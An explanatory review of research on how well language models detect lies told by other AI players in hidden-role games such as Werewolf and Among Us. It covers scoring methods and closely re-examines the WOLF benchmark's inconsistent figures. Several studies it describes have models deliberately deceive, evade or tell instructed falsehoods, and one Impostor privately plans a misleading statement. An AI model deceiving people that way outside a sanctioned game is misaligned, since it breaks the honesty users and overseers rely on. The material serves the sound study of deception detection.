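# How well language models detect lies told by other players, and how role and length of interaction affect it

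## Hidden-role games and how lie detection is scored

In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Mafia, Among Us and Avalon, a few players secretly work against the rest, who have to find them through talk and votes. Since about 2023, researchers have had language models play these games, partly to learn how well a model can tell that another player is lying. That other player, called the peer, is usually a language model too.

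Language models detect other players' lies somewhat better than chance, but usually not by much. In *WOLF*, a benchmark built on Werewolf, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had players rate their peers' statements for suspicion. When a deceptive statement was paired at random with an honest one, the deceptive one had the higher rating only 55 to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed five models single remarks from Chinese Werewolf games, half of them by wolves. The models identified the speaker's side correctly 60.8 to 70.2% of the time, depending on the model. The speaker's role also matters, because honest players with something to hide attract suspicion too. Whether longer play improves detection is less certain than published accounts suggest. Agarwal and colleagues report that suspicion of Werewolves rises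 over the rounds, but later rounds include only the players who survived the earlier ones.

The two sets of figures can't be compared directly because they were scored differently. In the first, a statement counted as deceptive if its speaker privately admitted it was, while in the second, the correct answer was the side the speaker played for.

### One game of Werewolf

A common version of Werewolf for language models has eight players: four Villagers, two Werewolves, a Seer and a Doctor. Agarwal and colleagues use this roster, as does *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a platform where models compete at chess, poker and Werewolf. A program deals the roles in secret. The Werewolves know who each other are, while everyone else knows only their own role.

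The game opens at night. In the Game Arena version, the Doctor chooses one player to protect, but cannot choose itself or the player it protected the night before. The Seer picks a player and learns that player's role. The Werewolves then choose a victim, who leaves the game unless the Doctor protected them.

In the morning, a moderator announces who died and reveals the dead player's role. The survivors then take turns speaking for at most two rounds, though in WOLF they bid to speak early. Nobody can see what anyone else did at night, so the debate consists largely of claims that listeners cannot check at the time, such as a player saying it is the Seer or that another player's silence yesterday looks bad. The players then vote to exile someone, and the moderator reveals the exiled player's role. The player with the most votes is exiled, and a tie exiles nobody, but WOLF requires a majority.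 The cycle repeats until both Werewolves are out and the village side wins, or until there are as many Werewolves as other players and the Werewolves win.

The village has little room for error. It starts with six players against two. If the Doctor saves no one and the village exiles one of its own on each of the first two days, the count goes to 5–2, 4–2, 3–2 and then 2–2, at which point the village loses.

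The village's win rate is an unreliable measure of lie detection because small rule changes can shift it substantially. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had a single model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats in 500 games under each of several rule sets. Under the standard rules, the village won 73.4% of games. The Seer could reveal its role immediately and the Doctor could protect it every night, which left the Werewolves with no good response. The village won only 56.7% when the researchers stopped the Doctor from protecting itself or repeating a choice, let tied votes pass without an elimination, and rotated the speaking and voting order. Because the model was the same throughout, the drop reflects the rules rather than a weaker ability to detect lies.

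Researchers accept these complications because hidden-role games let them check whether a model meant to mislead, which nobody can know for sure in ordinary conversation. The program records each player's role, and the complete record of talk, votes and night actions can be checked later. The rules also give players a reason to lie. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes this case for Among Us, where most players are Crewmates who do tasks around a map and a few are Impostors who kill them. Impostors have to deceive to survive, and Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or identifying the Impostors, so experimenters don't have to script the lies. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, adds that a model must play both sides, so one game tests its ability both to detect manipulation and to produce it, without putting real people at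 risk.

The drawback of Werewolf as a test is that it is artificial. Its rules allow lying, and every player knows from the start that two of the eight are enemies. A model that does well has been warned to expect lies, which would seldom happen in ordinary work.

### Three possible correct answers

Much of the earlier work with these games recorded only wins and losses. Scoring lie detection requires a verdict on each statement or player, and something to compare it with. The player who judges is the observer, and the player being judged is the target. An observer may either give a yes-or-no verdict, flagging a statement as deceptive, or give a suspicion score between 0 (full trust) and 1 (certainty of deception). A few studies don't use verdicts. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026), for example, measures how an accusation changes an observer's beliefs about both the accuser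 and the accused. Most studies, though, compare verdicts with a right answer, which can come from three sources.

One source of labels is the speaker. In WOLF, after every public statement, the player who made it privately reports whether it was deceptive and, if so, how: by omission, distortion, diversion or fabrication. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) had earlier asked people playing Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, to mark both their own deliberate lies and the messages they took to be lies. Self-labels are useful because only the speaker has direct access to its intent, but a language model's report about its intent is itself generated text. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are subjective and that asking players to assess themselves may change how they play.

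Statements can also be labelled by the speaker's role, which takes no extra work or judgment. Everything a secret opponent says counts as deceptive, and everything else counts as honest. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) defines all utterances by the mafia as lies, gives GPT-4-Turbo the transcripts of finished games, and uses the model's success at naming the two mafia players as an inverse measure of how well they lied. But role labels describe players, and Cui and colleagues warn against treating them as facts about sentences, because a wolf can state facts and a villager can be wrong. They also warn of a "role-topic confound". Seers talk about their inspections because that is their job, so a detector that compares all wolves with all honest players may be picking up who has inspections to report. Cui and colleagues therefore limit their main comparison to ordinary wolves and ordinary villagers.

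The third method checks a statement against what its speaker knew at the time. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the speaker believes to be false. So an honest mistake does not count, but a player who accuses Red while believing Red is innocent has told a knowing falsehood, even if Red later turns out to be the Impostor.

A few invented remarks from a Werewolf game show how far the three answers diverge.

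| Remark | Self-label | Role label | Check against the speaker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Werewolf says, truthfully, "Nobody died last night." | Either, depending on whether the speaker regards it as a diversion | Deceptive | Honest |
| A Villager says "Player 3 is a Werewolf", believes it, and is wrong. | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| The Seer has found a Werewolf and talks only about the order of voting. | Possibly deceptive, by omission | Honest | No false assertion |
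| The Seer has found a Werewolf and says "I know no more than you do." | Deceptive | Honest | Deceptive |

Suppose an observer flags only the Werewolf's true remark and the Seer's talk about voting order. Scoring by role label gives it one hit and one false accusation. Scoring by the speakers' own reports may give it two hits. The check against knowledge gives it no hits and counts the Seer's actual lie as missed.

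Hollinsworth and colleagues keep the two questions of role and falsity apart in their labels for Among Us. Each statement from a meeting gets two letters. The first stands for the speaker's side: D for an Impostor, H for a Crewmate. The second is D if the public statement is a falsehood given what the player knew, and H if it is not. A judge model decides the second letter in two passes, and the researchers kept a statement only when both passes agreed. That gives four groups:

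- HH, a Crewmate who asserts nothing it knows to be false
- HD, a Crewmate who tells a falsehood
- DH, an Impostor who asserts nothing it knows to be false
- DD, an Impostor who tells a falsehood

One of their DH examples is an Impostor that has killed a crewmate and then proposes, in the meeting, that everyone discuss who was in which room and when. The proposal contains no false claim. In an HD example a Crewmate claims to have seen another player crawl through a vent, something only Impostors can do. The role label would get both of these wrong if the aim were to find false statements. (Crewmates rarely lie unprompted, so the researchers produced the HD statements by instructing models to tell a specific falsehood.)

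Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude statements that the judge considers misleading but that contain no false assertion. Yet in its private reasoning for that DH example, the Impostor plans a "concise and misleading statement", and it might well have labeled its own remark deceptive. Such evasions are a large part of skilled play, so a study that leaves them out or counts them as honest measures a narrower ability than one that counts them as deceptive.

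### Counting hits and false accusations

Once the correct answers are set, the scoring arithmetic is the same for all three. For example, if 20 of 100 statements are lies, an observer might catch 12 of them and also flag 24 honest statements as lies.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Honest statements | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged statements that are lies (12 of 36, or 33%). Recall is the share of lies that the observer flags (12 of 20, or 60%). The false positive rate is the share of honest statements that it flags (24 of 80, or 30%). Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The observer caught 12 lies and left 56 honest statements unflagged, so it was right on 68 of 100 statements, or 68%.

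An observer that never accuses anyone detects no lies, yet its accuracy is 80%, higher than the 68% in the example, because it is right about all 80 honest statements. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging recall with the share of honest statements correctly left unflagged. The observer in the example scores 65%, the average of 60% and 70%. The one that never accuses scores 50%, the average of 0% and 100%, which is the same as guessing.

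Precision has a problem of its own, in that it depends heavily on how common lies are. The share of statements that are in fact deceptive is the base rate, 20% in the example, and the relation is:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With the example's numbers, the numerator is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, the denominator is 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.36, and the precision is one third. With the same recall and false positive rate, the observer's precision rises to 67% in a game where half the statements are lies, and to 82% where 70% are. An observer that flags every statement has a precision equal to the base rate of lies, so a reported precision means little without that base rate.

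Rare lies have the opposite effect, as data from the Diplomacy players show. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* counts 2,276 messages between people. Senders marked 45 of these as lies and recipients suspected 162, but only five messages were on both lists. Precision was therefore about 3% and recall about 11%, with a false positive rate of 7%. Recipients suspected lies slightly more often than honest messages, but five correct detections are too few to support a strong conclusion. Their accuracy was 91%, and it would have been 98% if they had trusted every message.

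Accuracy depends on the base rate too, in a simpler way. It is a weighted average of how the observer does on lies and how it does on truths:

accuracy = base rate × (accuracy on lies) + (1 − base rate) × (accuracy on truths)

Accuracy on lies is recall, and accuracy on truths is 1 minus the false positive rate. In the example, overall accuracy is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 70% = 68%. Psychologists call this relation the Park–Levine model, after Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine. People usually lean towards belief, a tendency known as truth bias, so they judge honest messages more accurately than lies. Levine explains that their overall accuracy must therefore rise in a straight line as the share of honest messages grows. Levine, Clare and colleagues, in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, varied that share in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants.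 They found the straight-line effect in each, both when the judges took part in the conversation and when they only watched. The accuracy of an observer that leans towards disbelief would fall as the share of honest messages grows.

For this reason, *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*, a paper on human lie detection, recommends that researchers report accuracy separately for lies and truths, along with the proportions of each. It warns that in practice, when nearly everyone is honest, a method with a high false positive rate will accuse many innocent people for each liar it finds.

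### Where to set the threshold

Turning suspicion scores into flags requires a threshold. Suppose the observer in the example got its 36 flags by marking every statement it rated 0.5 or higher. The other two rows of this invented table show what the same ratings might yield at a stricter and a looser threshold.

| Flag statements rated at least | Lies caught (of 20) | Honest statements flagged (of 80) | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
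|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 56% | 25% | 5% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 33% | 60% | 30% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 17 | 52 | 25% | 85% | 65% | 45% |

Raising the threshold never adds flagged statements, so recall falls or stays the same. Precision usually rises, because the statements no longer flagged are those the observer was least sure about. The strict setting misses three in four lies. It still has the best accuracy, but only because it flags almost no honest statements, which outnumber lies four to one.

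How readily a model should flag lies depends on the consequences of its mistakes. In Werewolf, a wrong exile removes an ally and brings the Werewolves closer to equal numbers, but a village too cautious to exile anyone still loses a player on most nights. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), a study of a variant with an added Jester role, concludes that a high-confidence flag from GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek is close to certain proof, and that Llama's confident flags are less dependable. This finding is about precision when only high-confidence flags count, and a model can have high precision while missing most lies.

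ROC AUC summarises performance across all thresholds. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to loose, and AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest statement, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Straight lines drawn through the three settings in the table give an area of about 0.69. Because AUC compares lies with honest statements one pair at a time, it doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it more comparable across studies than precision or accuracy. Some studies also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which does depend on the base rate. An observer that guesses scores roughly 0.2 when 20% of statements are lies and 0.7 when 70% are.

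AUC depends only on the order of the scores. An observer that gave every lie 0.9 and every honest statement 0.8 would have a perfect AUC of 1 while rating every statement a probable lie. The Brier score also depends on the values of the scores. It is the average squared difference between each suspicion score and the truth (1 for a lie, 0 for an honest statement), so lower is better. A suspicion score of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if the statement was a lie and 0.81 if it was honest. On the example's mix of statements, the observer with the perfect AUC has a Brier score of 0.51, worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 0.5 every time.

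The score rewards calibration, meaning that about 60% of the statements given a suspicion of 0.6 should turn out to be deceptive. But an observer can also score well without knowing which statements are lies. If 20 of 100 statements were lies, an observer that knew this base rate and gave every statement a suspicion of 0.2 would score 0.16.

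## Players judging each statement: precision, recall and the base rate

Agarwal and colleagues report nearly all of these measures for one set of games, so readers can check WOLF's figures against each other. When players flagged a statement as deceptive, they were right 71–73% of the time (precision). An observer that flagged every statement would have had about the same precision, because about 72% of the judgments concerned statements that their own speakers had called deceptive.

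### How WOLF collects judgments

Before each turn in WOLF, every living player bids a whole number to show how much it wants to speak, and the highest bidder makes a short public statement. *Triadic Werewolf*, which reuses WOLF's code with a changed set of roles, explains that this lets a player with a strong accusation or a defence speak sooner. After the debate, the players vote and give their reasons in public. Anyone who received a vote may answer, and a second vote decides whether anyone leaves the game.

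The speaker labels each statement in private, while every other living player rates it for suspicion and either flags it or does not. Suppose a Villager says "Player 6 has been very quiet" while six other players are alive, and labels the remark honest. If two of the six flag it, the remark adds two false positives and four true negatives to the results.

The program also keeps a running score of how suspicious each player is of every other player. In the version that *Triadic Werewolf* describes, the new score is 0.7 times the latest rating plus 0.3 times the old score. If an observer's score for a player is 0.2 and the observer rates that player's next statement 0.9, the score rises to 0.69. If the observer rates the following statement 0.2, the score falls only to about 0.35, because it still includes the earlier suspicion of that player.

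The observers include the two Werewolves, who know each other's role. This gives them information that Villagers lack, although it doesn't tell them whether a particular statement is deceptive. The pooled results combine Werewolves' judgments with Villagers'.

WOLF appeared in 2025 as a workshop paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In the paper, Agarwal and colleagues do not name the language model that played the games, so readers cannot tell which system the results describe or how newer ones compare. They published their code and state that they also released the prompts, outputs and logs so that others can relabel the statements.

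### Most of the judged statements were deceptive

Agarwal and colleagues give an overall precision of 71–73%, recall of 48–61% and accuracy of 52%. They also list how many judgments fell into each of the four possible outcomes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker called it deceptive | 702 | 526 | 1,228 |
| Speaker called it honest | 213 | 270 | 483 |
| Total | 915 | 796 | 1,711 |

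These counts do not match the published percentages. They give a precision of 77% (702 of 915), a recall of 57% (702 of 1,228) and an accuracy of 57% (972 of 1,711). The observers flagged 213 of the 483 honest statements, a false positive rate of 44%, so balanced accuracy is also about 57%.

The base rate is 1,228 of 1,711, or 72%. The next table compares the observers with two strategies that require no judgment: flagging every statement, and flagging 53% of statements at random, which is the rate at which the observers flagged them.

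| | Published overall figure | Recalculated from the counts | Flag everything | Flag 53% at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 72% | 77% | 72% | 72% |
| Recall | 48% | 57% | 100% | 53% |
| Accuracy | 52% | 57% | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 40% (implied) | 44% | 100% | 53% |
| Balanced accuracy | 54% (implied) | 57% | 50% | 50% |

Flagging every statement as deceptive matches the published precision and beats the observers' accuracy by 15 points. It would also score 0.84 on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, whereas Agarwal and colleagues report 0.58 and the counts give 0.66. When most statements are deceptive, these measures give high scores to an observer that suspects everyone, even though such an observer is useless to a village choosing whom to exile.

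If the observers had placed their 915 flags at random, about 657 would have landed on deceptive statements. They correctly flagged 702, about 45 more. Overall, they flagged 57% of deceptive statements and 44% of honest ones.

That difference is larger than sampling error would usually produce in 1,711 independent judgments. But these judgments are not independent, because several observers rated each statement after hearing the same debate, and one persuasive accusation could sway them all. The true margin of error is therefore wider than a simple calculation would give, and working it out would require the game logs.

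Players were usually right when they flagged a statement as a lie, but they missed many lies. Their precision was high mainly because there were so few honest statements to flag by mistake. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the result as caution, which often explains high precision with low recall. But cautious players would also have left honest statements alone, and these players flagged 44% of them.

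It is unclear how Agarwal and colleagues calculated their overall precision and recall. Their figures for each role match the counts, and the role counts add up to the overall counts. But the overall recall is 48%, lower than the recall for any single role (51 to 61%), and pooling the roles cannot produce that result. They may have calculated precision and recall for each game and then averaged them, which would give a game with few judgments as much weight as a game with many.

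The main point holds even if the published figures are correct. Precision of 72%, recall of 48% and accuracy of 52% are consistent only if about 68% of the judged statements were deceptive. The false positive rate would then be about 40%, and the balanced accuracy would be 54%, slightly lower than the recalculated figure.

### What the suspicion scores add

The suspicion scores separate lies from honest statements hardly any better than the flags do, even though the scores can distinguish an observer that is nearly sure from one that is mildly doubtful. Agarwal and colleagues report a ROC AUC of 0.55 to 0.58 for the scores, depending on the role.

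This agrees closely with the recalculation. If each statement is only flagged or not flagged, the ROC curve has a single point between its two corners, and the area under the two straight lines through that point equals the balanced accuracy. Here that area is (1 + 0.57 − 0.44) / 2, or about 0.57. The full range of suspicion scores gives almost the same area, so the finer ratings added little information to the flags.

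The AUPRC looks far better, at 0.75 to 0.77, but this is only three to five points above the score for guessing, which equals the base rate of about 0.72 for these judgments. Agarwal and colleagues take the observers' AUPRC as a sign that a suitable threshold could turn suspicion into a usable signal.

The AUC and AUPRC results are consistent under a rough model in which the suspicion scores of lies and of honest statements follow bell curves of equal width, just far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.565. With 72% of statements deceptive, the AUPRC would be about 0.76, in the middle of the reported range. The same observer would get about 0.45 if 40% of statements were deceptive.

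The Brier scores, where lower is better, run from 0.26 to 0.29. Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25, and answering 0.72 every time would score 0.20. So the players' ratings were less accurate as probabilities than either constant, even though they ranked lies slightly above honest statements, which is all that AUC measures.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the scores as underconfident because average suspicion was lower than the true share of deceptive statements, but this explains only part of the error. Average suspicion across the statements in their breakdown by type of deception is about 0.57. An observer that rated every statement 0.57 would score 0.22 at a base rate of 72%, so being too trusting on average adds about 0.02 to the error. The rest of the gap comes from ratings that varied without closely enough matching which statements were deceptive.

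They suggest that recalibration could improve detection without changing how the models play. If recalibration means mapping each score to a more realistic probability without changing the scores' order, it would improve the Brier score but not the AUC, so the observers would be no better at telling which of two statements was the lie.

### The same observer where lies are rarer

Few conversations outside a hidden-role game consist mostly of deception. To see what WOLF's result would mean elsewhere, one can keep the recall of 57% and the false positive rate of 44% and change only the share of lies. For every 1,000 statements:

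| Share of statements that are lies | Lies caught | Honest statements flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 412 | 123 | 77% |
| 50% | 286 | 220 | 56% |
| 25% | 143 | 331 | 30% |
| 10% | 57 | 397 | 13% |
| 5% | 29 | 419 | 6% |

The last row has 50 lies. The observer flags 448 statements as lies, catching 29 of the 50 and missing 21. A person who checked every flagged statement would question more than 14 honest statements for each lie found.

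This doesn't show up in accuracy, which stays between 56 and 57% in every row because the observer does about equally well on lies and on honest statements. In the last row, an observer that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate.

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but would not improve precision much. In the bell-curve model above, a threshold that flagged only 5% of honest statements would catch about 8% of lies. With 50 lies among 1,000 statements, the observer would catch four lies and wrongly flag 48 honest statements, so precision would still be about 8%.

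The projection assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when lies become rare. The straight-line effect that Levine and colleagues found in people gives this some support, because it would follow if accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths each stayed constant as the mix changed. WOLF has no comparable test for models. Its players judge statements in a game where lies are expected, and in a setting where they are not, a model might flag far fewer statements, both true and false. That could reduce both false alarms and lies caught, with an uncertain effect on precision. Cui and colleagues similarly warn against treating their own Werewolf study as a ready-to-use lie detector or applying it to human speakers. The table shows what WOLF's error rates would imply if they held where lies are rare, but no one has measured them in such a setting.

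### Where WOLF's numbers disagree

The paper's abstract gives 7,320 statements from 100 games, while the conference page gives 7,230. Two digits were probably swapped in one of them, and the difference has no practical effect.

The gaps between the abstract and the tables are much larger. The table of self-labels by role covers 324 statements. Over 100 games, that would be about three statements a game, too few for even one debate. Ten games with 32.4 statements each would give exactly 324. The table of deception types covers 710 statements, which is roughly what ten games would produce at the conference page's rate of 72 a game. That rate is plausible, since *Triadic Werewolf* logged 3,992 statements in 60 ten-player games, or about 67 a game. So the tables, rather than the abstract, seem to leave out most of the material.

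The 1,711 judgments cannot cover all the games either. Every debate has at least two listeners, so 7,230 statements would produce more than 14,000 judgments if every listener rated every statement. Agarwal and colleagues label the table as covering 100 runs and base their margins of error on 100 independent games. If the table draws on a small fraction of those games, its results are much less certain than the label suggests.

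The figures for how often players deceive conflict as well:

- According to the abstract, Werewolves make deceptive statements in 31% of their turns, but in the table by role they label 56 of 74 statements deceptive, or 76%. The figures could be compatible if "turns" included votes and night actions as well as speech.
- The table of deception types lists 426 of its 710 statements under "none", which leaves 40% deceptive, compared with 72% of the judgments.

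The 40% figure would change what counts as good precision. The AUPRC near 0.75 suggests that at least the calibration figures come from a sample in which about 70% of the statements were deceptive. But the type table gives no evidence that observers could detect deception, since they flagged 48% of the deceptive statements and 51% of the rest, weighted by the number of statements.

The rows of the accuracy table are labeled by role, but it is also unclear whether these are the roles of the observers or of the targets.

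| Role in the table | Judgments | Speaker called it deceptive | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 521 | 73% | 82% | 61% | 37% | 62% |
| Werewolf | 426 | 63% | 67% | 58% | 51% | 54% |
| Seer | 377 | 75% | 80% | 51% | 38% | 56% |
| Doctor | 387 | 76% | 79% | 57% | 51% | 53% |

The table's title, "Observer accuracy by role", suggests that each row gives the role of the player judging. In that case, Villagers were the best judges, with a balanced accuracy of 62%, and Werewolves gained little from knowing each other's identity. But the abstract describes results by the role of the player being judged, with higher precision for detecting Werewolves and more false positives against Villagers. If the rows give that role instead, the table contradicts both claims, because Werewolves have the lowest precision and Villagers the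 lowest false positive rate. Players would also have flagged 55% of Werewolves' statements and 53% of everyone else's, barely distinguishing between the sides.

The counts do not settle whether the roles are those of the observers or the targets. If they are observers, the four Villagers would have made 521 judgments, about 130 each, while the single Seer made 377, although each player is supposed to judge every statement it is alive to hear. If they are targets, the Seer and the Doctor would have drawn 764 judgments, but the table of self-labels lists only 100 statements for the two roles combined, on which seven listeners could make at most 700 judgments. The two tables must therefore cover different games, or at least one must contain a mistake.

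WOLF does not show strong detection, whichever of its inconsistent figures is used. The recalculated balanced accuracy is 57%, the published figures imply 54%, and the type table puts the observers slightly below chance. The inconsistencies do rule out fine comparisons, such as whether Villagers judge better than Doctors.

### How far to trust the speaker's label

All these results take the speaker's word for whether its statement was deceptive, which lets a Werewolf's harmless remark count as honest. By their own account, WOLF's Werewolves were honest in 18 of the 74 statements in the table by role. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a Werewolf collection that includes 1,673 statements by Werewolves and their allies in which a judge model found no falsehood. A role label would call every one a lie. (They gave each of their four groups the same number of statements, so the figure does not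 show how common harmless statements are in play.)

There is also some evidence that self-labels pick up real differences between statements by players in the same role, which role labels would miss. *Triadic Werewolf* adds a Jester, who wins if the others exile it. When GPT-4.1 played every seat, the few Jester statements that the speaker labelled truthful drew an average suspicion of 0.18 in games without the study's learning procedure. GPT-4.1 Jester statements labelled as omission and distortion drew average suspicions of 0.88 and 0.86.

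But the labels in WOLF have a serious problem. Villagers called 107 of their own 150 statements (71%) deceptive, nearly as high a share as the Werewolves did. An ordinary Villager has no secret power to protect and benefits when the truth comes out. It may sometimes bluff to provoke a reaction, but it has little reason to deceive its own side that often.

*Triadic Werewolf* suggests that the game does not always produce this result. It used much the same code with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Villagers labelled 0–7% of their own statements deceptive, and Werewolves 95–100%. The two studies differ in their models, roles and list of deception types, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. WOLF's model may have applied "omission", the most common type in its table, to anything a speaker left unsaid. A Villager that voiced one suspicion but not another would then have counted as deceptive.

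Self-labels can depend heavily on the model even when the role is the same. The Doctor in *Triadic Werewolf* has only its role to hide. GPT-4.1 labelled none of the Doctor's statements deceptive after the first day, Llama labelled 20–33% of them deceptive, and DeepSeek's share varied between 0 and 100% from round to round. Some of this variation may come from different ways of playing the Doctor, and some probably comes from different ideas of what counts as deception. An observer with a stricter or looser idea of deception than the speaker's would score lower as a result.

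If many honest statements are labelled deceptive, even a good observer will score poorly. Suppose 20 out of 100 statements are real lies, and the speakers label all 20 as deceptive, along with 52 honest statements. The apparent base rate is then 72%, as in WOLF.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real lies, labelled deceptive | 16 | 4 |
| Honest statements, labelled deceptive | 16 | 36 |
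| Honest statements, labelled honest | 8 | 20 |

This observer catches 80% of the real lies and flags 30% of the honest statements, so its balanced accuracy is 75%. When it is scored against the speakers' labels, its recall is 44% (32 of 72), its false positive rate is 29%, and its balanced accuracy falls to 58%, about what WOLF's players achieved. Its precision, however, rises from a true 40% to an apparent 80%. WOLF's figures could therefore come from observers that are bad at spotting lies or from fairly good observers scored against bad labels, and the published tables don't contain enough information to tell which.

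The results in *Triadic Werewolf* are consistent with the second explanation but do not prove it. Observers correctly judged 80–93% of statements by Werewolves and Jesters, and 74–90% of those by Villagers. Werewolves and Jesters labelled nearly all their own statements deceptive, and Villagers almost none of theirs, so the first range is close to recall and the second to the share of honest statements left unflagged. Together they give a balanced accuracy of roughly 77–92%, far above WOLF's.

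But the labels follow the roles so closely that an observer only has to work out which players are on the deceptive side and flag everything they say. The Jester makes this easier by trying to look suspicious, and the Werewolves, who were also among the judges, knew their partner from the start. The study did not log each observer's true and false positives, so readers cannot recalculate precision and recall as they can for WOLF. If its most favourable figures (93% of lies caught and 10% of honest statements flagged) held in a setting where one statement in twenty was a lie, precision would be only 33%.

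*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,000 statements from simulated games of Avalon, in which a hidden minority sabotages the group's missions. The researchers' pipeline assigns the player one of 37 tactics, from "evidence sharing" to "hard lying", before a model writes each statement, rather than asking the speaker afterwards. Another model then checks that the statement fits the tactic. The tactics include deceiving with the truth, as in "truthful misdirection", and half-truths that good players tell to protect themselves. Two of the four players who receive tactics in each game are evil, so flagging every statement as deceptive would have a precision of 50% by role, compared with 72% in WOLF.

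A drawback of this design is that the players don't choose when to deceive. A model instructed to write a "half-truth" may produce a more recognisable one than a player that uses one to survive a vote, so an observer's score on such statements may overstate how well it would detect lies that players choose to tell during a game.

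## Why honest players with secrets are suspected

Agarwal and colleagues averaged the suspicion ratings in WOLF by the speaker's role and found that the Seer and the Doctor, who both play for the village, were rated more suspicious than the Werewolves.

| Speaker's role | Statements | Speaker called it deceptive | Average suspicion | Average share of observers flagging it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 71% | 47.9% | 49.8% |
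| Werewolf | 74 | 76% | 53.3% | 60.1% |
| Seer | 61 | 74% | 55.1% | 61.8% |
| Doctor | 39 | 69% | 60.8% | 60.5% |

Observers flagged the Seer only 1.7 points more often than the Werewolves, and the Doctor 0.4 points more often. With so few statements, another batch of games could easily reverse either gap. All three roles differ from the Villagers by at least ten points. It is safer to conclude that observers could not tell the special roles from the Werewolves than that they found the special roles more suspicious.

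How often speakers labeled their own statements deceptive does not explain how much suspicion each role drew. Doctors labeled the smallest share of their statements deceptive but drew the highest average suspicion, while Villagers labeled a similar share deceptive and drew the lowest.

The 60.8% figure for suspicion of the Doctor is also unstable. Agarwal and colleagues report 44–46% in their round-by-round results, level with the Villagers, and rounds in that range could not average 60.8%. They report 50–54% in their end-of-game ratings.

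### How a secret turns into suspicion

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the suspicion to these players withholding information. The Seer can expose a Werewolf and the Doctor can block a kill, so the Werewolves want both dead. The Seer and the Doctor therefore have reason to hide their roles from everyone, including their allies. In *Triadic Werewolf*, the Doctor is instructed not to reveal itself unless absolutely necessary. Other players may also ask for secrecy, as in a game log in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) where one player advises the Seer and the Doctor to stay hidden unless they have a very strong reason to come forward.

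Suppose the Seer has learned overnight that Player 3 is a Werewolf. If it announces this, the Werewolves may well kill it the next night, so it argues against Player 3 without giving its real reason. When asked why it is so sure, it says "Just a feeling." A Werewolf trying to exile an innocent player would sound much the same, firm but with little support, because it can't give its real reason either. Observers who notice the evasion can't see the motive behind it.

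WOLF adds to the suspicion of honest players with secrets by counting omission as a type of deception. Under this definition, an observer who suspects the Seer is withholding information is right to flag the statement as deceptive, even if voting to eliminate the Seer would be wrong.

Some invented numbers show how this weakens evasiveness as a clue. A Villager faces seven other players: two Werewolves, the Seer, the Doctor and three Villagers. Before anyone speaks, the chance that a given player is a Werewolf is 2 in 7, or 29%. Suppose that Werewolves and special roles answer evasively 60% of the time, and ordinary Villagers 30%. After an evasive answer, the chance that the speaker is a Werewolf is

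(2 × 0.6) / (2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.3) = 36%

A player who answers evasively has a 36% chance of being a Werewolf and the same chance of being the Seer or the Doctor. If the Seer and the Doctor spoke as plainly as Villagers, the chance that an evasive player is a Werewolf would be 44%.

Concealment is supposed to reduce suspicion. *Learning to Discuss Strategically* (2024), a study of the shorter variant One Night Ultimate Werewolf, treats it as a basic skill for every player. Werewolves need it to avoid detection, and special roles such as the Seer can use it early in the discussion to avoid suspicion. Openness can also draw suspicion. In one of the study's examples, a player volunteers its original role at the start, and the human analysis calls its claims suspicious.

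### What happens when the secret comes out

If withholding causes the suspicion, disclosure should reduce it. Agarwal and colleagues report that suspicion of the Seer averaged 57.2% before it revealed its findings and 48.5% afterwards, close to the average for Villagers.

This fits the explanation, but the "after" figure probably comes from very few statements. The Seer's overall average is 55.1%, much closer to the "before" figure, so if all three averages cover the same statements, only about 15 of the Seer's 61 statements came after a reveal. The comparison also mixes different games and stages of play, since a Seer who dies early may never reveal anything.

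A Seer who reveals its findings often also accuses someone, and accusing can itself make a player look more trustworthy. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, 40 open-weight models rated players on a scale from −3 (village) to +3 (wolf). After a direct accusation, their ratings of the accuser moved towards village by an average of 0.51 if the accuser was honest and 0.34 if it was a wolf. Among models with at least 30 billion parameters, the shift was 0.44 for honest accusers and 0.08 for wolves. Some of the drop in suspicion of the Seer could therefore come from the accusation rather than from revealing a secret. Testing Seers who reveal only that another player is innocent would better separate the two effects.

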